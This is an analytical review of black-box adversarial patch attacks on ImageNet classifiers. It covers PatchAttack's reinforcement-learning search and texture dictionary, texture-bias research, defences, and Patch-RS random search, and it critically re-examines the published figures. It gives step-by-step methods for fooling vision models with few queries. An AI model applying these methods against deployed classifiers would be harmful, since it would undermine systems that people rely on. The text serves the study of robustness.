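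A toy policy chooses between two positions, L and R, each with probability 0.5, and its reward omits the area term. The attacker samples each position once. A rectangle at L leaves the true-class score at 0.9 and one at R lowers it to 0.2, so the rewards are $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$ and $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$. Subtracting their mean, −1.26, gives −1.04 for L and +1.04 for R. The policy's raw scores for L and R both start at 0. For a softmax, the gradient of $\ln P$ is then +0.5 with respect to the sampled position's raw score and −0.5 with respect to the other. With a step size of 1, averaging over the two samples lowers L's raw score by 0.52 and raises R's by 0.52, which increases the probability of choosing R from 0.50 to 0.74.

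Subtracting the mean matters because the reward can never be positive. If both samples had landed on R, the raw rewards of −0.22 would have lowered its probability to about 0.45, even though R is the better position. With the mean subtracted, both values are 0 and the policy doesn't change. The number subtracted is called a baseline. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016) explain that a baseline makes the estimated gradient less noisy. They often use a running average of past results. Yang and colleagues also subtract a baseline.

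In the real attack, all twelve coordinates share a single reward. If one rectangle covers a dog's head and the other two lie on the grass, a good result makes all three placements more likely. The two useless placements lose this credit only after many samples in which they appear without the good one, and each sample requires a query.

### A new agent for every picture

Yang and colleagues train the agent from scratch for each picture and reward it only after it has made all its choices. The classifier never processes a picture with only the first rectangle in place, so the agent can't base later choices on how the classifier responds to earlier ones. The sequence of decisions is mainly a convenient way to write down a probability distribution over whole arrangements. Training the policy is the search, and it produces one patched picture rather than an attacker that could fool the next picture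 in a single try.

Bello and colleagues draw the same distinction for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. In their "pretraining" method, a policy learns from many maps and then proposes tours for new ones with its weights fixed. In "active search", the policy starts out random and learns on a single map, while the program keeps the best tour found so far. Yang and colleagues' attack is a form of active search. It needs no training set, so it can't fail because new pictures differ from old ones. But it has to learn from scratch on every picture. Bello and colleagues got their best results by combining the two methods.

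Tierney (2021), in *Efficient Active Search for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, considers plain active search uncompetitive because adjusting all the weights for each problem takes so much time and memory. This is less of a problem for a patch attacker with a small policy network, but each query to somebody else's classifier may cost money or attract attention, whereas measuring the length of a tour takes almost no computation.

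### Areas and queries on ResNet50

Yang and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet validation images, allowing 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. They also tried a coloured version, in which the agent takes seven actions per rectangle because it also chooses red, green and blue values. The "sampling" rows below show results for Fawzi and Frossard's method with grey rectangles.

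| Attack on ResNet50 | Outcome | Average area covered (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, sampling, grey | 0.40% still correct | 18.05 | 10,000 |
| Untargeted, learned, grey | 0.00% still correct | 6.57 | 9,659 |
| Untargeted, learned, coloured | 0.00% still correct | 5.41 | 9,681 |
| Targeted, sampling, grey | 23.2% given target label | 71.54 | 50,000 |
| Targeted, learned, coloured | 25.9% given target label | 18.45 | 28,361 |

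ResNet50 labelled 72.8 per cent of the pictures correctly before the attack, and all three untargeted attacks brought this close to zero. The attacks differed in how much of the picture they covered. In a 224 × 224 picture, 18.05 per cent is the area of a square 95 pixels wide, and 6.57 per cent is the area of one 57 pixels wide. The results were similar for three other convolutional networks, DenseNet121, ResNeXt50 and MobileNet-V2, where sampling covered 17 to 20 per cent of the picture and learned grey rectangles covered 5 to 8 per cent.

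The grey attacks share the same search space, so this is fair evidence that the learned search finds smaller arrangements. It is less certain how much of the gap comes from learning, because the size of the rectangles depends on how strongly each method penalises area, and the sampler is at a disadvantage when the task is to find one best arrangement. Yang and colleagues also compared sampling and learning when both could use colours and textures.

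The untargeted results hardly support a claim of query efficiency for the plain rectangles. The sampler uses 10,000 queries by design, because it draws 10,000 arrangements and keeps the best, and the learned grey attack saved only 341 of them. It stops early when the reward has practically ceased to change over three consecutive iterations. (As printed, the rule tests the logarithm of the reward, which is undefined because the reward is negative. Yang and colleagues presumably mean the reward itself.)

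Shu and colleagues had already found that a policy like this one learns slowly at first. They attacked AlexNet with 3D objects that it recognised confidently, one from each of 55 classes. The average probability of the true class was 64 per cent at the start and 66 per cent after 100 iterations, then fell to 19 per cent after 300 and 2 per cent after 500. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial, lowered the probability to 44 per cent after 100 iterations but only to 25 per cent after 500. If plain rectangles behave similarly, an attacker with a few hundred queries would do better with another search method.

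### Does a plain patch only remove information?

In the targeted setting, the coloured rectangles produced the chosen label for only about a quarter of the pictures. The sampler did about as well, but it covered 72 per cent of the picture, so a person might not recognise the object either. Yang and colleagues argue that the rates are low because a plain patch can remove information from a picture but can't add any. They use this argument to motivate their next version, which fills the patches with texture and nearly always reaches the target.

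The argument fits how a classifier picks its label. Suppose the raw scores for a photograph are 10 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for toaster. Covering the cat's face might lower the cat score to 4, making "dog" the highest-scoring label. That is enough for an untargeted attack, but it doesn't help an attacker who wants "toaster", because hiding parts of the cat promotes the strongest remaining class and provides no evidence for a toaster.

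Taken literally, though, the explanation conflicts with Yang and colleagues' own results. If a patch only hid what lies under it, its colour wouldn't matter, yet letting the agent choose colours cut the average area on ResNet50 by almost a fifth. It is also hard to explain why the targeted attack raised the share of pictures that ResNet50 gave the target label from 0.1 to 25.9 per cent. Hiding parts of a picture could produce the target label if the classifier already rated it almost as likely as the correct one. With 999 wrong labels, this is unlikely to be true of a quarter of the pictures unless the targets were unusually easy.

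The explanation fits worst for a network built to resist small-norm attacks by smoothing adversarial noise out of its internal features. Coloured rectangles reduced its accuracy from 61.6 per cent to zero while covering an average of 0.48 per cent of the picture, about as much as a 16 × 16 square. Rectangles that small can't hide much of an object in most photographs, so they must have introduced something that disturbed the network. Targeted attacks on the same network succeeded for 38.3 per cent of the pictures and covered 6.39 per cent of the area, a higher success rate than on ResNet50 with a third of the area covered.

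Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) show in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that plain patches can add misleading cues to a picture. They studied a common debugging technique, in which researchers black out part of a picture to find out how much a classifier relied on it. They divided 10,000 ImageNet pictures into 16 × 16 squares and blacked out more and more of them. When they had covered half of each picture at random, ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a picture of a flatworm with randomly scattered black squares as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern resembles.

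ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues covered the least important squares first, so the loss of the object can't be the main cause. By the time they had covered a quarter of the picture, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, which is essentially the grey of Yang and colleagues' rectangles, gave much the same result as black. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly suggests that removing pixels at random may change a classification more than removing them in an orderly way, because the pattern itself adds information.

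Three rectangles, however, look much less like a crossword than a grid of small squares does. Jain and colleagues found a weaker effect with very large squares, and their most striking results come from images with far more of their area covered than the 5 to 7 per cent in the untargeted attacks on ResNet50. Their experiment refutes the general claim that a plain patch adds no information, but it doesn't measure how much three rectangles add.

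A weaker version of Yang and colleagues' explanation could still be right. Plain rectangles do add evidence, such as edges, corners and flat areas of colour, but only for a few kinds of object. They may be enough to get an image classified as a "carton" or a "maze", but a "lionfish" needs stripes and spines that no flat rectangle can supply. The search probably wasn't the main obstacle. The targeted reward rises by 2.30 whenever the target's probability grows tenfold, even from one in a million to one in 100,000, so the agent had guidance from the start. The runs also ended after 28,361 queries on average, well short of the limit, although some may have settled too early on a poor arrangement. If the weaker version is right, the successes should cluster in classes with flat, geometric shapes, and sorting them by target class would be a simple test.

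Evidence from natural occlusions also suggests that the content of a patch matters. *OASIC* (2026) tested classifiers on occluded images and found that overlays of vegetation and rubble impaired classification more than smoke or uniform grey. The study concerned accidental obstructions, so it is more relevant to untargeted errors than to targeted ones.

Yang and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out the same squares affected a vision transformer much less than ResNet-50, and that a ResNet trained on partly covered pictures was also less affected. They covered squares at random or in order of importance, without searching for the most damaging arrangement, so an attacker who did search might still succeed against a transformer with plain rectangles. But the small areas in the ResNet-50 results are a poor guide to how much of the picture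 such an attack would need to cover.

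## PatchAttack's dictionary of textures

Yang and colleagues filled their patches with texture because a single-colour rectangle can't reproduce features such as a lionfish's stripes. Searching for suitable pixels one by one would take far too many queries, since a square patch covering 4 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture is about 45 pixels wide and holds some 6,000 colour values. They therefore prepared a dictionary of textures in advance, with 30 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attacker only has to pick a texture, cut a square out of it and decide where to put it.

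### Gram matrices as a description of texture

The recipe for the textures comes from Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They described a texture by the way VGG19 responds to it. Each layer of a convolutional network has many filters, or channels, and each filter looks for one kind of local pattern at every position in the picture. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, the layer's Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of filters:

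$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry is large when both filters respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix doesn't record where those places are.

Suppose a layer has only two filters, one for stripes and one for the colour orange, and the picture has four positions from left to right.

| Picture | Stripe responses | Orange responses | Stripe × stripe | Orange × orange | Stripe × orange |
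|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange stripes on the left | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Orange stripes on the right | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grey stripes on the left, plain orange on the right | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The Gram matrix does not change when the orange stripes move across the picture, but it does change when the stripes and the orange colour are moved to separate places, even if the amount of each stays the same.

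To make a new texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its Gram matrices matched those of a source image. When they matched only VGG19's lowest layer, the result was little better than noise. When they matched all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the new versions of natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, though the method sometimes failed on very regular structures such as brick walls. It also failed when they gave VGG19 random weights, so the textures depend on what the network has learned.

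The method preserves some shape because deeper filters respond to larger regions, and a single filter may respond to a whole eye or a length of striped fin. When Gatys and colleagues applied the method to an ordinary ImageNet photograph, the result scrambled the overall layout but kept local arrangements intact. Matching more layers kept larger pieces intact. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses essentially the same synthesis method.

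A Gram matrix also carries much information about an image's class. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of VGG19's last pooling layer alone. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.7 per cent of ImageNet validation pictures, compared with 88.6 per cent for VGG19 itself. Classifiers trained on Gram matrices from lower layers were less accurate.

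### From photographs to 30,000 textures

Yang and colleagues built the dictionary from ImageNet's training photographs, one class at a time:

1. They ran Grad-CAM on each photograph. This technique makes a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a class's score, here VGG19's. They scaled the map from 0 to 1 and masked out everything that scored 0.8 or less, so that a photograph of a lionfish would contribute its stripes and not the reef behind it.
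2. They computed Gram matrices at one layer in each of VGG19's first four blocks and joined the entries into a single list. These layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters, so each photograph gets a list of 348,160 numbers.
3. They sorted the lists into 30 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each list to the nearest of 30 centres, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats.
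4. For each centre $\bar G$, they started a new image $t$ from random noise and adjusted its pixels over 10,000 steps to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{texture}}=\lambda\,(\bar G-G_t)^2$$

where $G_t$ is the new image's own list and $\lambda$ is a constant.

ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, so a cluster averages the statistics of roughly 43 of them. Averaging their Gram matrices doesn't produce a blur, as averaging their pixels would. Each entry in a Gram matrix is a sum over positions, so the average matrix equals the Gram matrix of all the photographs laid side by side, divided by their number, apart from small effects at the seams. The synthesised image can therefore mix sharp pieces of texture from many photographs.

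The textures copy statistics of photographs, but their pixels are all synthetic. They also differ from the usual optimised patch, because no step of the synthesis is meant to raise a class score or fool a classifier. VGG19 still influenced them strongly. Its heat maps determined which parts of each photograph counted, and its filters determined which statistics the synthesis preserved, so the dictionary contains a classifier's selection of what is typical of each class.

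### Five choices per patch

An agent makes five choices to place a patch: two coordinates for its position in the picture, one of the target class's 30 textures, and two coordinates for where to cut the square out of the texture image. The patch size is fixed in advance, so the reward is the same as in the rectangle attack but without the penalty on area.

If the texture images are as large as the picture, a 45-pixel patch allows about 180 values for each coordinate and some 30 billion combinations in all, far fewer than the $10^{28}$ arrangements of three plain rectangles. A much larger share of the texture combinations is useful, because every one contains texture from the class the attacker wants.

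The attacker trains a separate agent for each patch. The first agent places one patch. If the classifier still gives the right label, or doesn't give the target label in a targeted attack, a second agent learns to add another patch to the patched picture. This continues until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit. Each agent gets a reward for its own patch and can adapt to the classifier's response to the earlier ones, which a single agent placing three rectangles at once could not do. However, a later agent can't move a badly placed earlier patch.

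Yang and colleagues choose textures according to the target class, but they don't specify which class's textures an untargeted attack should use.

### Results on ResNet50

They tested the textured patches on the same 1,000 pictures as the rectangles, with the same query limits.

| Attack on ResNet50 | Patches allowed | Outcome | Average area covered (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 4, each 4% of the picture | 0.30% still correct | 5.06 | 1,137 |
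| Untargeted | 8, each 2% | 0.30% still correct | 3.10 | 983 |
| Targeted | 10, each 2% | 97.6% given target label | 7.80 | 15,728 |
| Targeted | 10, each 4% | 99.7% given target label | 9.97 | 8,643 |
| Targeted | 10, each 10% | 100.0% given target label | 15.36 | 3,747 |

Coloured rectangles had produced the target label for only 25.9 per cent of these pictures. With textures, the targeted attack almost never fails, and an attacker can use larger patches to make fewer queries or smaller ones to cover less of the picture. At 4 per cent each, the average covered area equals about two and a half patches per picture. Targeted success was similar on the other three convolutional networks, at 99.7 to 99.9 per cent for patches of this size. None of the four is a VGG network, so textures made with VGG19 are useful against other designs, at least when the attacker can search through them.

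In untargeted attacks, textures mainly reduced the number of queries. Coloured rectangles had already brought ResNet50's accuracy to zero while covering little of the picture, but they needed about ten times as many queries as the smaller textured patches. On MobileNet-V2, the rectangles even covered slightly less of the picture than the 4 per cent textured patches.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from texture, because Yang and colleagues also fixed the patches' size and shape and trained an agent for each patch. An attack with plain squares placed one at a time would have separated these effects. For the targeted results, though, texture is by far the most likely cause.

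A more informative control would have used squares cut from the original photographs. Yang and colleagues didn't try this, so their experiments don't show whether the synthesis improved on the photographs or merely reproduced something already in them.

### Three defences

Yang and colleagues then attacked three defended networks. The first was the denoising network from the rectangle experiments, a ResNet152 trained on small-norm adversarial examples. Its defence, Feature Denoising, replaces each internal feature with a weighted average of similar features elsewhere in the picture. The second was a ResNet50 with Local Gradients Smoothing, a patch defence that finds areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and smooths them before classification. The third was trained on pictures with misleading textures. The table shows targeted attacks with up to ten patches of 4 per cent each.

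| Network | Given target label (%) | Average area covered (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, undefended | 99.7 | 9.97 | 8,643 |
| ResNet152 with Feature Denoising | 94.6 | 13.40 | 13,932 |
| ResNet50 with Local Gradients Smoothing | 97.5 | 13.25 | Not reported |
| ResNet trained on misleading textures | 100.0 | 10.31 | 9,229 |

The Feature Denoising network had resisted small-norm attacks, still labelling 45.5 per cent of pictures correctly after a 100-step white-box attack. Untargeted textured patches cut its accuracy to between 1.3 and 1.6 per cent after about 900 queries. Targeted attacks were harder, needing about 60 per cent more queries than on ResNet50 and covering a third more of the picture. With the smallest patches, only 84.0 per cent of targeted attacks succeeded. The defence may not account for the whole difference, because the defended network is a ResNet152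 rather than a ResNet50.

Even a single textured patch covers at least 2 per cent of the picture, whereas coloured rectangles needed an average of 0.48 per cent against this network. The textured attack uses fewer queries, but a person looking for tampering would have more to see.

Yang and colleagues call the extra area needed against Local Gradients Smoothing slight, but it is also about a third. The defence targets the abrupt changes between pixels that are common in optimised patches, and the dictionary's textures may have fewer of them. Every query also goes to the defended classifier, so the agent can learn which textures survive the smoothing. None of the three defences directly limits how much evidence one small region can contribute to a class score, the weakness Xiang and colleagues had found in ResNet-50.

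### The texture-bias claim

Yang and colleagues expected the network trained on misleading textures to be the hardest to attack. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which argued that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture, while people go by shape.

Geirhos and colleagues' main evidence was a set of 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made these by style transfer, which uses Gram matrices to impose one picture's texture on another's layout. Among answers that matched either object, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent and VGG-16 17.2 per cent. The networks' preference for texture was less pronounced when the researchers instead cut textures to fit an object's silhouette.

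To change this preference, they made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every picture takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so an object's texture no longer predicts its class. A ResNet-50 trained only on these pictures chose the shape in 81 per cent of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

PatchAttack also succeeded against this network, which should have resisted it if texture bias explained the attack's success. Untargeted attacks cut the network's accuracy from 73.70 per cent to between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. Targeted attacks were about as successful as on ResNet50 and took about as much effort.

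But Yang and colleagues probably tested a different network from the one with the strong shape preference. Geirhos and colleagues give the following ImageNet accuracies for their ResNet-50s:

| Trained on | Then fine-tuned on | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | – | 76.13 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | – | 60.18 |
| Both | – | 74.59 |
| Both | ImageNet | 76.72 |

An accuracy of 73.70 per cent on 1,000 pictures is far too high for the network trained only on stylised pictures, since chance would move the result by only about three points either way. The fine-tuned network, which Geirhos and colleagues call Shape-ResNet, fits the result best. An ordinary ResNet50 scored 72.80 per cent on Yang and colleagues' sample, 3.3 points below its score on the full validation set. If the sample was equally hard for Shape-ResNet, that network would have scored about 73.4 per cent. The result could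 also have come from the network trained on both sets without fine-tuning.

Shape-ResNet doesn't prefer shape. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives it a shape score of only 20.5 per cent, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-50's. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs apparently brought back the preference for texture. If this was the network in the test, PatchAttack unsurprisingly worked as well on it as on ResNet-50, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about shape-based recognition.

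A real preference for shape might not have helped much anyway. Mummadi and colleagues found that some networks with a stronger shape preference performed worse on corrupted images than networks trained only on stylised pictures (*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, 2021). They studied ordinary corruptions, not patches, but they showed that a higher score on the shape test does not by itself make a network more robust.

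### Testing the texture-bias claim again

Other researchers soon questioned whether texture bias was built into convolutional networks. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) trained networks on images with conflicting shape and texture cues and found that they learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Networks trained on ImageNet still classified by texture most of the time, regardless of architecture and training objective.

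In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the original experiment more directly. They pointed out that its "texture" cues also contained colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of an object's outline. Style transfer had spread those cues over both the object and the background, which gave them an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. The human participants had answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

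Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time, instead of putting two in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 pictures for each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the tiles. The coarser grid mainly breaks up the overall layout, while the finer one also breaks up local parts. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. The table shows the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the original.

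| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance considerably. However, the treatments they compared were not equally strong. In a check on 800 pictures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the measured texture, but the finer shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the measured shape. Shuffling also creates new edges between tiles, and they acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the networks. In further tests, though, networks did better with only shape than with only texture,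 which supports their conclusion.

The claim that convolutional networks are inherently texture-biased therefore looks much weaker than it did when Yang and colleagues wrote. PatchAttack's results fit either account, because its textures contain both kinds of cue. Gatys and colleagues' method preserves local arrangements, so a patch of lionfish texture can include recognisable bits of fin.

Even a small piece of a picture can be enough to identify an object. Geirhos and colleagues describe BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that can only use small squares of the picture, without relating distant parts to each other. With squares of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 86.4 per cent of ImageNet pictures. PatchAttack's smallest patches are about 32 pixels wide, so they could hold a similar amount of evidence.

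The attack shows that a few small regions with the local appearance of the target class can outweigh an object that is still mostly visible, but not what the network relies on in an unaltered photograph. A network could use shape whenever no strong texture conflicts with it and still be fooled by a patch chosen from thousands of candidates. One way to separate the effects of texture and local shape would be to build a second dictionary from only VGG19's lowest layers, which preserve very little local shape, and measure how far the targeted success rate falls.

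### A dictionary of optimised patches

For comparison, Yang and colleagues also made a dictionary of optimised patches for all 1,000 classes, using Brown and colleagues' white-box method with VGG19 as the surrogate model. The patches covered 8.95 per cent of the picture.

| Network | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, patched (%) | Given target label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (used to make the patches) | Not reported | 0.2 | 98.2 |
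| ResNet50 | 72.8 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.1 | 57.8 | 1.7 |
| ResNeXt50 | 76.2 | 65.3 | 0.1 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.8 | 56.0 | 0.1 |

The optimised patches almost always produced the target label on VGG19 but hardly ever on the other networks. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure on other networks to overfitting and take it as evidence that their texture dictionary is better designed. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both dictionaries were built from VGG19 without access to the other four networks.

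The attacks themselves, however, ran under very different conditions. The textured attack could use any part of any of 30 textures, try many positions and place as many as ten patches, with up to 50,000 queries to test what worked on the target network. Yang and colleagues report no search or queries for the optimised patches, and from their description, it appears that each picture got one patch of fixed size.

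That difference could account for much of the gap. If an attack worked once in every 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success in 8,643 tries would be above 99.9 per cent. The real benefit of searching would be smaller, because tries on the same picture aren't independent and optimised patches might never work on some pictures. But a 0.1 per cent success rate from a single try is very weak evidence of how the same patches would do after thousands of tries.

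Optimisation can also produce better results than these single-network patches suggest. Pintor and colleagues trained smaller patches on three networks and reached targeted success rates of about 10 per cent on some networks not used in training, without any search.

The experiment shows that patches optimised on VGG19 transfer poorly when an attacker simply pastes them in. To find out which dictionary has the more effective patterns, researchers would have to give both the same number of candidates, the same choice of crops and positions, and the same query budget. A simpler test would instead paste a randomly chosen piece of texture at a random position, with no queries.

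## Random search compared with reinforcement learning

PatchAttack combined a trained agent with a dictionary of textures, and most of its experiments changed both at once. But in an appendix, Yang and colleagues gave Fawzi and Frossard's sampler the same choices as their agent, first coloured rectangles and then textures, and compared the two on ResNet50.

| Patch content | Goal | Search | Outcome | Average area covered (%) | Average queries |
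|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Untargeted | Sampling | 0.20% still correct | 16.88 | 10,000 |
| Colours | Untargeted | Learned | 0.00% still correct | 5.41 | 9,681 |
| Colours | Targeted | Sampling | 24.8% given target label | 69.63 | 50,000 |
| Colours | Targeted | Learned | 25.9% given target label | 18.45 | 28,361 |
| Textures | Untargeted | Sampling | 1.10% still correct | 5.42 | 3,522.5 |
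| Textures | Untargeted | Learned | 0.30% still correct | 5.06 | 1,137 |
| Textures | Targeted | Sampling | 99.8% given target label | 10.89 | 14,345 |
| Textures | Targeted | Learned | 99.7% given target label | 9.97 | 8,643 |

Almost all of the targeted success comes from the textures, which raised the sampler's success rate from 24.8 to 99.8 per cent. Replacing the sampler with the agent changed the rate by at most about one percentage point. Yang and colleagues also credit the dictionary for the targeted success. With rectangles of any size, the agent found much smaller arrangements than the sampler, but this advantage nearly disappears when every patch has the same size.

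The agent used about a third as many queries as the sampler in the untargeted attack and 60 per cent as many in the targeted one, but some of this gap may come from how the experimenters ran the sampler. In the untargeted attack, the sampler averaged 3,522.5 queries over 1,000 pictures, a total of 3,522,500, which is exactly 1,409 blocks of 2,500. Its targeted total is exactly 2,869 blocks of 5,000. Blocks of these sizes would result if the experimenters divided the limits of 10,000 and 50,000 queries equally among the four or ten patches allowed. The patch areas also fit this explanation, since 1,409 patches of 4 per cent would cover an average of 5.6 per cent of each picture, or slightly less with overlap.

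So the sampler probably used its full allotment of draws on every patch, even when an early draw had already fooled ResNet50. Yang and colleagues say their agent repeats its cycle only until the attack succeeds. If so, the comparison overstates how many draws sampling needs, and a sampler that stopped at its first success might have matched or beaten the agent.

### How Patch-RS works

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, did without learning altogether. Their patch attack, Patch-RS, uses random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s that makes a random change to the current solution and keeps it only if the result improves. For an untargeted attack, the quantity to reduce is the margin

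$$L = z_y-\max_{r\neq y} z_r$$

where $z_y$ is the raw score of the correct class and the second term is the highest score among the other classes. The classifier makes an error as soon as $L$ falls below zero. For a targeted attack, Patch-RS instead reduces the negative log-probability of the target class. An untargeted attack with a 20 × 20 patch and 10,000 queries goes like this:

1. Start with a black patch and paint 1,000 squares of random size and position on it. Each square has one of eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue to either 0 or 1. Put the patch somewhere in the picture.
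2. Propose one change. Four times out of five, this is a new coloured square painted somewhere on the patch. The fifth time, it is a new location for the whole patch.
3. Query the classifier. If $L$ has fallen, keep the change. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat from step 2, making the changes smaller over time. The largest allowed shift starts at three quarters of the picture's width, or 168 pixels, and falls steadily to zero. The painted squares are about 13 pixels wide at first, 3 pixels wide after 500 queries and a single pixel wide after about 4,000. Towards the end, each change affects only one colour channel of one pixel.
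5. Stop when the classifier makes an error or the queries run out.

If the raw scores are 9 for cat and 7 for dog, the margin is 2. A red square changes them to 8.5 and 7.2, which reduces the margin to 1.3, so Patch-RS keeps the square. Moving the patch left then raises the margin to 1.6, so Patch-RS moves it back. Fawzi and Frossard's random walk would sometimes accept this move to explore. Patch-RS never accepts a change that raises the margin, and relies on its large early changes to avoid getting stuck in a poor position.

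Patch-RS also avoids the credit-assignment problem that slows PatchAttack's agent. It changes one thing at a time, so any difference in the margin must come from that change.

It may still seem surprising that blind trial and error works on a picture with 150,528 colour values. Croce and colleagues analyse a simpler case, in which the classifier is linear, each of its $d$ inputs is either 0 or 1, and the attacker may change any $k$ of them. The attacker starts with $k$ arbitrary inputs and swaps one at a time for another chosen at random. Suppose it is enough for all $k$ to be among the $m$ most useful inputs, and $i$ of them already are. A random swap then removes a poor input with probability $(k-i)/k$ and adds a useful one with probability $(m-i)/(d-k)$. If none of the starting inputs is useful, the expected number of queries is

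$$\mathbb{E}[t]=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{k\,(d-k)}{(k-i)(m-i)}$$

For $d$ = 150,528 and $k$ = 150, finding exactly the best 150 inputs would take about 37 million queries. If any 150 of the best 15,000 are good enough, it would take about 8,500, far fewer than testing every input once would require. Real networks aren't linear and a patch can't scatter its pixels, so these numbers are only a guide. Still, random search is probably practical when many different solutions would work, which seems to be common given how easily these networks are fooled.

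### One small patch on 500 pictures

Croce and colleagues tested Patch-RS and PatchAttack on 500 ImageNet pictures, allowing each attack only one patch per picture. Untargeted attacks used 20 × 20 pixel patches and up to 10,000 queries. Targeted attacks used 40 × 40 pixel patches and up to 50,000 queries, with a random target class for each picture. The results are averages over five runs.

| Attack | Network | Patch-RS success (%) | PatchAttack success (%) | Patch-RS mean queries | PatchAttack mean queries |
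|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | VGG | 87.8 | 46.1 | 2,160 | 6,085 |
| Untargeted | ResNet | 79.5 | 49.0 | 2,808 | 5,722 |
| Targeted | VGG | 72.7 | 5.1 | 22,912 | 29,934 |
| Targeted | ResNet | 55.6 | 6.0 | 30,290 | 31,690 |

PatchAttack's 5 per cent success rate is far below the rate of over 99 per cent in Yang and colleagues' own tests. The main difference is the area available. The two patch sizes cover 0.8 and 3.2 per cent of a 224 × 224 picture. Yang and colleagues allowed up to ten patches in targeted attacks, and against ResNet50 these together covered an average of between 8 and 15 per cent of the picture. Even their smallest patch, at 2 per cent, was two and a half times as large as a 20 × 20 square. A small patch also shows less of the texture, because the agent crops the texture image without shrinking it.

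The test therefore shows that PatchAttack depends heavily on having a large enough patch, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the two attacks also fill the patch differently. PatchAttack must choose from a fixed set of textures. If the texture images are as large as the picture, a 20 × 20 patch allows about 50 billion combinations of texture, crop and location. Patch-RS can produce about $10^{361}$ patterns from its eight colours alone, and it fits the pattern to the individual picture and network. The result could be due as much to the advantage of optimised pixels over ready-made textures as to the advantage of random search over reinforcement learning.

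Another of their comparisons keeps the content the same and uses LOAP, an attack that adjusts the patch's pixels by gradient and moves the patch in small steps. With access to the network's gradients, LOAP reached the target class on 99.4 per cent of pictures for VGG and 94.8 per cent for ResNet. A working 40 × 40 pattern therefore exists for nearly every picture, and when Patch-RS fails, it is usually because it did not find one. When LOAP had to estimate the gradients from queries, its targeted success fell to 23.9 and 18.4 per cent, well below Patch-RS's. This is good evidence that random search works better than gradient estimation, but neither method learns a policy.

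Nobody has established a similar upper limit for the texture dictionary. Perhaps very few pictures have any single 40 × 40 crop that would produce the target label, in which case a better search couldn't have helped PatchAttack. On VGG, the targeted attack failed on 95 per cent of pictures but used only about 30,000 of its 50,000 queries on average. PatchAttack stops early when the reward stops changing, so this must have happened long before the limit in most runs. That is consistent with a lack of suitable crops, but the agent could also have converged on a poor crop too soon.

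The agent's settings may have contributed to this. For the untargeted attack, Croce and colleagues got the best settings from PatchAttack's authors, who recommended 25 policy updates with 400 sampled patches per update. For the targeted attack, they based the settings on the published code and doubled the number of samples per update to 1,000, which gave 50 updates in total. Using the extra queries for more updates might have worked better. Patch-RS, by comparison, can improve its patch at every query.

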